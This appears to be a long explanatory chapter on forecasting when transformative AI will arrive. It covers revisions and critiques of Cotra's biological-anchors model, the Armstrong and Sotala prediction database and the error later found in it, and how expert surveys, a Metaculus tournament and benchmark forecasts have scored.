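John Crox made two changes to the model in February 2025. One was to replace its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements of recent trends. By his account, effective computation was growing about 12-fold a year, whereas the original settings implied about 2.5-fold. This change alone moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034.

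Crox also changed the training requirement. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research work, and used Davidson's assumptions to extrapolate to 100%. This reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. Crox's average across several scenarios was 2030.

The growth rates come from data, but the 2.5% is mostly a judgement. Crox said it was hard to ground empirically and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His most aggressive scenario started from 10% and had AI doing all economic work by the end of 2026, which will almost certainly not happen. His conservative scenario started from 1%, assumed a sharp slowdown in the growth of computation, and gave a date of 2036.

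### Alexander's comparison

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast and thought she had been right about a great deal. Companies built giant data centres, larger training runs produced more capable AI, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and he mainly blamed the forecast of how fast algorithms would improve. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold.

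OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 10²³ FLOP. Alexander put the distance still to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which implies a requirement of about 10³⁵. The time needed at each rate is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years.

Counting from 2020, the first rate gives 2042 and the second gives 2032.

Crox's figures for the same comparison, 2.5 and 12, give about 30 years (2050) and 11 years (2031). His lower rate fits both Cotra's published median, much better, and her assumptions. If prices halve every 2.5 years, algorithms improve by 30% a year and spending doubles every two years, effective computation grows about 2.4 times a year. Alexander's essay also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computation, before accounting for algorithms, so the essay may have used that number in the wrong place. But both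 comparisons show that Cotra's growth rate was much too low.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but this leaves out Crox's second change. Measured growth moves the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the rest of the move depends on a guess about how much research AI could already do. Faster algorithms therefore explain much, but not all, of the shift in the forecasts.

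The 12-year estimate also assumes that growth continues at the same rate until 2032. Crox thought the current pace could last only until around 2030, because after that the leading companies would each have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of data centres. In his central scenario, growth in computation therefore slows gradually from 2025. If effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year until 2025 and by a factor of only 6 a year after that, developers would have covered about five of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2025 and would need another nine years for the rest. The date would then move only from 2032 to 2034.

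### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra had called algorithmic progress the weakest part of her model. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part than on any other main component.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. An older study of six other fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

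Cotra then chose a slower rate than the paper's. Researchers could work directly on image recognition because they had a clear test for it, but nobody had trained a transformative AI, so nobody could measure whether a new method reduced the compute needed to train one. Transformative AI might also need progress in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer a faster rate.

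Those readers were right. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more to discover.

| What was measured or assumed | Time for the requirement to halve | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Cotra's assumption | 2 to 3 years | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
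| Image recognition, a larger study from 2022 | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |

The last two rows come from Epoch AI, whose work on image recognition covered a hundred programs instead of six. Its later estimate for language models has a wide 95% range. If physical computation grows 3.6 times a year, twelve orders of magnitude take about 15 years at the low end of that range and about nine at the high end, which gives dates from 2029 to 2035.

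Even that range may be too narrow. Earlier work implied that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested the main inventions on small models, added estimates for the others, and could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

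Cotra's formula multiplies computing power by algorithmic efficiency as if the two grew independently. If the best algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, slower growth in computing power would also slow the measured progress in algorithms. There is also no guarantee of another invention as valuable as the transformer.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was much simpler than it looked. He thought the result followed almost entirely from the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper at the usual rate. If they do, someone can eventually afford any amount of computation, including enough to repeat evolution. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image recognition.

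Alexander rejects the main objection because a model that assumes computers will get cheaper is still useful for estimating when they will be cheap enough. But he thinks nostalgebraist was right that such a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

Cotra's report devotes many pages to biology, but an assumption about software that she had hardly researched mattered more to the date, a weakness the report shares with Moravec's forecasts. At growth of 3.6 times a year, to which algorithms contribute a factor of 1.3, twelve orders of magnitude take 22 years. Raising the algorithmic factor to the measured 3.0 and leaving everything else alone cuts that to 13 years. A hundredfold error in Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by less than four years.

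Cotra's decision to slow the rate mattered less than her choice to measure progress by image recognition. If she had used the 16-month halving time unchanged, the wait would have been about 18 years. But the same paper had reported faster progress in some transformers and some systems trained by trial and error, so evidence for a higher rate was available in 2020.

Two years after the draft, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed a related problem and concluded that the model was overconfident. Cotra gave the training requirement a probability distribution but used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, so the model left out the possibility that she was badly wrong about either. Using ranges for both would have given more probability to very early dates, and probably to very late ones.

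*Open Thread 422* (2026) reported another weak point, found by David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog. Cotra estimated AI's efficiency partly by comparing human technology with nature, for instance dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons suggested that a machine would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. But they don't depend on the state of AI algorithms in 2020. Someone making the same comparisons in 2000 would have got much the same answer and called it the requirement with the algorithms of 2000.

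The starting year matters a lot. If better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, it falls 256-fold in 20 years. If they cut it to a third every year, it falls about 3.5-billion-fold over the same period. Nobody knows which year's algorithms the comparison describes, so this part of the estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude even if all the biology is right.

### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

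Yudkowsky objected to the method itself, which the subtitle of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* calls "The Trick That Never Works". He thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake of using biology to estimate how much computation AGI requires. Moravec had used the speed of a brain and Cotra the computation needed to train a network, but both assumed that the first AGI would resemble the AI of their own time. Yudkowsky expected somebody to find a different method that needed less computation first, in which case Cotra's parameters might describe features that the first AGI did not have.

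He also doubted that existing methods would get there. He suspected that GPT-3's design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving at around the level he imagined for GPT-4, which did not exist yet.

Finally, Yudkowsky pointed out that a median of about 2050 was suspiciously close to 30 years away. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. If people find 30 years a respectable answer, they may unintentionally adjust uncertain inputs until they get it.

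Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the model. He defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard. He thought that training a brain-sized network by brute force would be expensive but would probably produce AGI. By the time somebody could afford to do this, somebody would have built AGI either that way or by a new, cheaper method. He therefore treated the date when brute-force training becomes affordable as a soft upper limit on when AGI will arrive.

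Karnofsky also thought Moravec was poor evidence against the method. Karnofsky's own median for transformative AI was about 2060. If that was right, Moravec's 1988 forecast of between 2010 and 2020 was impressively close, when most people at the time expected nothing like it. Karnofsky also argued that past forecasts did not fit Platt's joke very well, and that people who had read the same report came to different conclusions. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew others with medians of 15 years or less.

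Karnofsky's defence is a good reason not to treat 2052 as a deadline, but it doesn't quite match what Cotra wrote. She agreed that the model left out cheaper methods, but she thought other factors made its dates too early, and she recommended reading the result as "a rough central estimate", neither particularly cautious nor particularly bold. AGI in 2030 would be well ahead of the forecast on her reading. Karnofsky's reading allows for that, but it also allows for any other date before the limit, which makes the forecast hard to test.

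The evidence since 2021 has mostly contradicted Yudkowsky's prediction of a new method. The most capable AI systems are still large neural networks, and larger training runs have kept improving them. They are now far more capable than GPT-4, and GPT-5 scored much higher than it on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. These gains don't cleanly test his prediction about GPT-3's design, because engineers changed more than the size. Since 2024, engineers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, which noticeably sped up progress on longer tasks. Alexander considers this too small a change to be the new method Yudkowsky predicted.

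Yudkowsky's view on timing looks better than Cotra's. He expected AGI before 2050 because either existing methods would work sooner than she thought or people would find better ones. Effective computation has grown much faster than she assumed, which supports the first possibility. His central claim, that nobody knows how much computation AGI requires, is still untested. If AGI arrives when effective computation is near 10³⁵, that will be evidence that the biological estimates were informative, but if it arrives at 10³⁰, or has not arrived at 10⁴⁰, Yudkowsky will have been right that they were uninformative.

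### What has been refuted

Cotra's median of 2052 has not been proven wrong, since that year is still 26 years away and there is no agreement that AGI or transformative AI already exists. But her forecast of algorithmic progress turned out to be wrong, and correcting the rate in the model gives a much earlier date.

The lifetime anchor, taken literally, has also failed. By Crox's figures, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, or 30 times the computation of a human lifetime, and GPT-4 was not AGI. This barely affects the forecast, because Cotra gave the anchor only 5% of the weight and thought the true requirement might be much higher.

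Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor has failed as well, because if AGI required only a horizon of seconds, it should exist by now. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reported in May 2026 that the best model it had tested could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time.

But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example. Developers trained these systems largely to predict the next word, which takes about a second, and the systems can now do work that takes a person hours. This suggests that short examples may be enough to teach much longer tasks. The short-horizon anchor requires at least 10²⁹ FLOP. Effective computation, if it grew 10.7 times a year from GPT-3's 10²³, would have reached 10²⁹ only in 2026, so it is too early to rule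 the anchor out.

Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel. Using only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates as using all six. This may mean that weighting several guesses worked as intended, or it may be luck.

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. She changed several parts of her reasoning, but did not simply raise the rate of algorithmic progress. She said the new date came mostly from further thought and conversation, and much less from events in the world. In a discussion published in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. That is a narrower milestone than transformative AI, so the two dates are not directly comparable.

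Some readers suspect that social pressure influenced these changes. People who worry about AI were moving towards earlier dates at the same time, and if the model's inputs were loose enough to produce medians from 2040 to 2090, that pressure could have affected which ones seemed reasonable. Alexander looked into this and became less inclined to believe it, because the paper Cotra used was the only recent study of its kind. That is a good defence of her choice of source, but it doesn't explain why she later changed her median without relying on new data.

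Not everyone shares Alexander's view that a date in the 2050s is implausible. The median forecast for HLMI among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 2047, only five years before Cotra's original date. But the survey recorded what many researchers believed, which is little evidence of whether her model was sound. With the measured growth rates, the model no longer supports 2052.

The first good test of the original forecast will come in 2031. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then, so her Brier score on that question will be 0.81 if it has arrived and 0.01 if it has not. A single outcome would still be weak evidence about her calibration, because events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

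## What 95 collected predictions show, and an error in the first analysis

People remember bold forecasts better than cautious ones, so the famous cases may not be typical. One way around this is to collect as many predictions as possible and look for patterns. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the results in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

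The database held 257 predictions made since 1950, but only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Some of the others described what would happen if a certain kind of AI existed, and some argued that AI was impossible. People who wrote that machines would never think gave no date, so the 95 leave out the most pessimistic people. The collection was also far from complete. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including some from surveys.

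### How each prediction became a single year

The 95 predictions came in many forms. To compare them, Armstrong gave each one a single "median" year, using these rules:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year a 50% probability, he used that year.
- For a group of experts, he used the median expert's answer.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without adjusting it. The list had about as many of one as of the other.

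Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" were harder to interpret because they could mean either a range or a deadline. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to judge which was meant.

These choices can greatly change the date assigned to a prediction. Under the midpoint rule, McCarthy's 1977 remark that intelligent machines would take "five to 500 years" becomes 2229. Measured in multiples, the middle of that range is 50 years (ten times five, and a tenth of 500), which gives 2027. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that a person who says AI will come "in about 100 years" probably means much the same as one who says "within about 100 years", but Armstrong's rules could put them 50 years apart.

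AI Impacts therefore recorded up to two years for each statement: the earliest year by which the statement implied that human-level AI would probably exist, and the latest year by which it implied that AI probably would not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080. This method is also flawed, because someone who agrees that there will be AI in 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060 even if she expects it by 2020.

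AI Impacts compared the methods on its own edited version of the data. The median date was 2030 by Armstrong's method and 2037 and 2033 by the other two, so the typical date doesn't depend much on the method. The averages were further apart, at 2046 and 2067, because a few very distant dates raise them.

One of the original 95 predictions was Armstrong's own. In 2007, he expected AI in 2207. When he released the data, he said he no longer stood by that date. He also published a copy of the data without his estimates and encouraged readers to decide on their rules first, then work out their own estimates.

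### Two popular beliefs about AI dates

Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict a welcome technology for the end of their own lives, just in time to benefit from it. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kelly suggested that people do this fairly innocently, because they find it hard to imagine the world after their death. He admitted that he had not checked many predictions.

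Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Of these, 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. That is close to chance, since about 18% would fall in that window if the dates were spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after it.

The forecasters' ages also count against the law. If it held, a 30-year-old would predict a much longer wait than a 70-year-old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives the correlation between age and predicted wait as −0.017, which is practically zero.

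The other belief is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away. A forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and will probably have moved on or retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. Armstrong and Sotala tested the belief on two groups, which they took to be experts and non-experts. In the first group, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) in the second. They called the first group's result weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

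Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. The time between when those predictions were made and the dates they gave followed much the same pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictions had the same biases as the failed ones.

The similar waits suggest that fifty years of research had hardly changed how far away people thought AI was, as one would expect if they were mostly guessing. The newer dates could still be right, because "twenty years" could be a good prediction in 2010 even though it was a bad one in 1960.

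Muehlhauser proposed a weaker version of the belief, that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to put it 10 to 50 years away. Anything sooner seems unreasonable to them if there is no clear path to it, and anything later seems overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. In 2016 he looked at a chart of published predictions and surveys and judged by eye that the median predicted date had moved about one year later with each passing year.

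People may once have kept predicting AI the same number of years away, but surveys since then do not show this pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that most surveys gave combined dates between 2035 and 2050 until 2016, after which the dates moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070. Sarma and colleagues point out that the median date for HLMI then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

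### The column that did not record expertise

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts and non-experts made the same predictions, so it seemed that nobody was an expert on AI timelines. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion was based on a misread spreadsheet.

The public data had no column that divided people into experts and non-experts. It did label how each forecaster had reached the date, using eight categories such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons, or that a non-expert had relied on the opinions of experts. Exactly 62 predictions had this label and 33 did not, which matches the sizes of the paper's two groups. Sotala suggested that the label had been mistakenly used to separate experts from non-experts,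 and Armstrong agreed that there was an error.

As a result, an AI researcher who supported a date with a model counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who reported what researchers thought counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about the robot Shakey, was in the expert group, and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were in the non-expert group. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both because they had relied on "expert authority" in one place and not in another. Grace noted that agreement between two groups is less surprising when they contain some of the same people, though these repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data.

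The finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions is therefore unsupported. This doesn't show that experts predict better, since nobody had compared the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had accidentally found that dates resting on "expert authority" look much like the rest. Grace thought this was unsurprising. Kurzweil's date, for instance, hardly changes whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

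The error does not affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law or the cluster around twenty years. The test did not use the column, and 34 of the 95 predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead regardless of how they are grouped.

Grace did not have time to redo the comparison, but Armstrong contributed a new chart to her article. He used four groups that AI Impacts had defined by what people worked on. The groups separated AGI researchers, who work on general intelligence itself, from other AI researchers.

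| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, but they are very small. The data include only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% is seven people, and the 13% for "others" could be one person out of eight. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". He still thought that every group except "others" clearly preferred dates 10 to 25 years ahead, a wider window than in the original test.

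AI Impacts found a similar difference in the median dates of predictions made since 2000, which were 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may understand the problem better, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The cleaned set of 65

AI Impacts' edited version of the database has 65 predictions. The editors removed survey results, duplicates, and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years. They also removed some entries that were not about general AI or that seemed to come from a biased search, and added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed.

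Predictions made before and after 2000 were similar. For any number of years ahead, the share of people who expected AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points between the two periods, which could easily be chance. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison is weak evidence about long-term changes.

The six predictions from before 1980 were different. All six gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is

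(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

AI Impacts concluded that these early forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones, which fits the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. The true probability is likely higher than 1.6%, because the calculation assumes that the six people made their predictions independently, and early AI was a small field. The result also applies only to people who published a date. In Michie's 1972 poll, the median answer was fifty years.

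### Who makes public predictions

Researchers who expect AI in twenty years have more reason to talk about it publicly than those who expect it in two centuries, because their prediction is more exciting. To estimate how much this affects public predictions, AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with public statements by similar kinds of people. Four of the comparisons gave a single figure for the difference.

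| Survey | Median in the survey | Median in similar people's public statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09, AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge, mostly people outside AI | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |

The other three surveys mixed several kinds of people, and their medians fell within the range for those groups' public statements. AI Impacts concluded that about half of the surveys gave dates about a decade later than the statements, and the other half gave roughly the same dates. This estimate is rough because very few people in the database count as "others", and because Kruel's interviews, which are somewhere between a survey and a set of statements, appear on both sides of the comparison.

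Surveys have selection problems too. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were leading AI experts, judging by how often their work was cited.

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. In Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser traced about 46 of the 65 predictions, or roughly 70%, to three small groups:

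- 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 came from a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them through mailing lists about the technological singularity.
- 23 came from the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

(These counts are approximate. Muehlhauser puts another 29 predictions under "other", which would make 75 instead of 65.)

Kruel's interviewees were a mixed group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. But he asked them all roughly the same question at about the same time. The futurists had discussed AI with one another for years, so their 18 predictions are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be.

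Muehlhauser suspected that the people who built the database had collected the predictions they could find most easily. They worked with MIRI, which had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was one of the 1990s futurists. Researchers with contacts in machine learning might have collected a rather different set. In his own reading, Muehlhauser found several suitable forecasts missing from the database. Much of the database also relied on secondary sources, and he often found that such sources did not match the originals.

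This weakens the evidence that AI is "always" twenty years away. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that the median interviewee who answered in full gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2035, about 24 years after the first interviews and within the window of 16 to 25 years. Part of the cluster may come from this one set of interviews around 2011 rather than from a habit forecasters have had since the 1950s.

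### Why experts might be bad at this

Armstrong and Sotala's second argument does not depend on the misread column. It draws on psychological research into which tasks experts do well. Experts tend to be good at tasks that they repeat often, that can be broken into parts, and that quickly show them whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts AGI is forecasting a machine that has never existed and will probably wait decades for the result. Armstrong and Sotala thought the task had only one clearly favourable feature, which is that people expect some errors.

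Forecasters can improve their chances by splitting the problem into parts, stating their reasoning as a model, or making shorter-term predictions that somebody can check. Armstrong and Sotala found that a surprisingly large number did none of these. Knowing a field well is also different from being good at predicting it. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers know the technology well enough to make educated guesses about its future, but add that these researchers' expertise is in AI research.

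The dates also suggest that many forecasters were far off. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and two predictions that far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone using an AI timeline should greatly increase its uncertainty. Grace, whom Muehlhauser quotes, agreed that the spread means many individual predictions are inaccurate, but pointed out that the predictions together could still be informative.

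### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between two kinds of progress. One is "grind", which comes from a lot of work and money, and which people are fairly good at predicting. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. Video games often come out late, but rarely absurdly late, even though making one takes much creative work.

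"Insight" means a new and unexpected idea, and it is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. AI researchers may not even know which ideas they are missing. Prediction would be easier if any one of several insights could lead to AI, but Armstrong and Sotala thought a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so.

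Forecasts that date AI to when computers match the brain assume that getting there takes only sustained work, with no new insights. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often did not argue for this assumption, and thought the 2008 roadmap to brain emulation was one of the few convincing arguments for it. The history of the worm makes that argument look weaker, because researchers had to invent new ways of measuring neurons after the wiring map was finished.

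*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) offers a more hopeful view of forecasting. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, as has progress on some measures of AI performance.

Both views can be right, depending on how many insights are missing. Suppose discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, and AGI needs n more of them. The expected wait is n/r years, with a standard deviation of √n/r. If AGI needs 100 modest discoveries and researchers make five a year on average, the expected wait is 20 years, with a standard deviation of two. If it needs a single great discovery of a kind made once every 20 years on average, the expected wait is still 20 years, but the standard deviation is also 20. A forecaster could be quite confident in the first case but would have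 to be very uncertain in the second.

Nobody knows what n is. Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the fall in the computation needed to train language models to a single discovery, the transformer, even though the steady fall for AI systems in general looks like the result of many small ones.

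## How predictions of narrower AI milestones have turned out

Nobody can check most predicted AGI dates yet. But forecasters have also made hundreds of smaller predictions, such as when a program will win at poker or what the best model will score on a mathematics test, and the dates for many of these have passed.

### The 2016 survey

In 2016 Katja Grace's team asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The 352 who replied, about a fifth of those invited, gave the years by which they thought each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

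In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median forecasts with what had happened. He counted six tasks that AI had managed sooner than forecast and six that came late or were overdue. By a stricter reading of his table, eight belong in the second group, though AI had done three of those within a year of the forecast date. AI managed two more, winning at poker and writing a high school history essay, in the forecast year. The remaining 16 were not due yet. The only badly wrong forecast was a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2022.

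Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* treated the same answers as probabilities. By February 2023 AI had done ten of the 32 tasks, and the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so they were about right on the overall pace.

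A score of 0.21 is not very good in itself. Somebody who gave every task the same 31% chance (10 out of 32) would have scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21,

although nobody in 2016 knew that 31% was the right number. The scoring was also a little harsh on the researchers, because it rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, it counted as 10% after five and a half years. They did have some idea of which tasks would come first, since shuffling their forecasts at random among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. Their main mistakes were to expect too little progress in writing and programming and too much in games and robotics.

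### How the wording affects the score

Grace's team defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. Perhaps some laboratory could have beaten Angry Birds by 2022 but didn't try. Rethink Priorities allowed for that extra year but could count only what laboratories had made public, so its total of ten is probably too low.

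The history essay also had to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. Alexander judged that AI had met this standard in 2023. Rethink Priorities judged that it had not, and a teacher who marked one of ChatGPT's essays gave it five out of nine, a strong pass but not a high mark. The two gradings otherwise agree on what AI had achieved.

As with HLMI, the form of the question affected these forecasts. When asked for a date, the researchers said AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty song in ten years, but when asked how likely this was within ten years, they said 27.5%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a consistent tendency to give later dates when asked for probabilities. Rethink Priorities found this less consistent across ten tasks it checked, with later dates for five, the same date for three and earlier dates for two.

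### The same questions six years later

Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part before. When Alexander graded the answers the next year, AI had done nine of the tasks, all sooner than forecast. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon.

AI had already done some of these tasks when the researchers answered. A program had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the median forecast for this was 2027. The researchers may have assumed that the question meant something harder, because nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That does not explain why they forecast waits of four to ten years for five tasks that ChatGPT managed three months after the survey closed.

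The 2022 forecasts look worse than they should because Alexander graded them so early. The earliest median date for any task was 2024, so in 2023 a task could only have arrived early or not yet arrived. The record of AGI dates is skewed the other way. The 2022 researchers still did badly, because if their probabilities had been accurate, only about three of the 32 tasks would ever have arrived before the year by which they gave it a 10% chance, and eight already had.

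Alexander's two gradings are also inconsistent. He counted transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video as done when he graded the 2016 forecasts, but as not done when he graded the 2022 forecasts.

He suspects that the researchers gave much the same waits in both surveys, putting tasks that sounded moderately hard five to ten years away. This worked in 2016 because many of those tasks did take about six years, but by 2022 some were only months away. The median task's forecast date moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved six years if the researchers had simply repeated their earlier waits, so the habit explains perhaps half of what happened. The great exception was mathematics, where the date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university contest, moved from 2051 to 2027.

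Researchers only partly corrected their forecasts after the success of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. But 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 survey still had later dates than in 2016.

One possible reason is who answers the surveys. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI, which would make the dates too early. But the surveys may also miss some of the best-informed people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers of the latest round think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey invites people who have published at six academic venues and those companies now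 publish less there.

### The Metaculus tournament

Professional forecasters might do better than AI researchers, who are not usually experts in prediction. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead, and there was prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

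The forecasters had given a range of values for each question, with probabilities attached. If they were unbiased, the true values should have fallen evenly across those ranges, about as often in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. Over all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. But this was partly because errors in different directions cancelled out:

- AI systems scored higher on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) than the forecasters expected.
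- Computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than they expected.
- Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, also came in slightly below the forecasts, but this could easily have been chance.

The forecasts were also not very accurate. Prieto used a score that gives zero to a forecast treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions on all subjects across Metaculus. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions that were due sooner or had more forecasters.

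Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort despite the prizes. He also doubts that all of them measured AI progress. The number of new papers in a six-month period, for instance, may depend on conference deadlines. The supercomputer ranking mostly covers machines built for scientific simulations, so the slow growth he found in computing power is weak evidence about the computers that AI companies use.

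### Mathematics and language benchmarks

The underestimates were largest for language models. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict AI benchmark scores. The benchmarks included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH, which has problems from contests for strong high school students. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but it reached 50%.

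Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower. The following year, he did better at predicting the scores for July 2023. The true values fell near the middle of his predicted ranges, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. One large surprise may have been enough to correct his forecasts, at least on those two tests.

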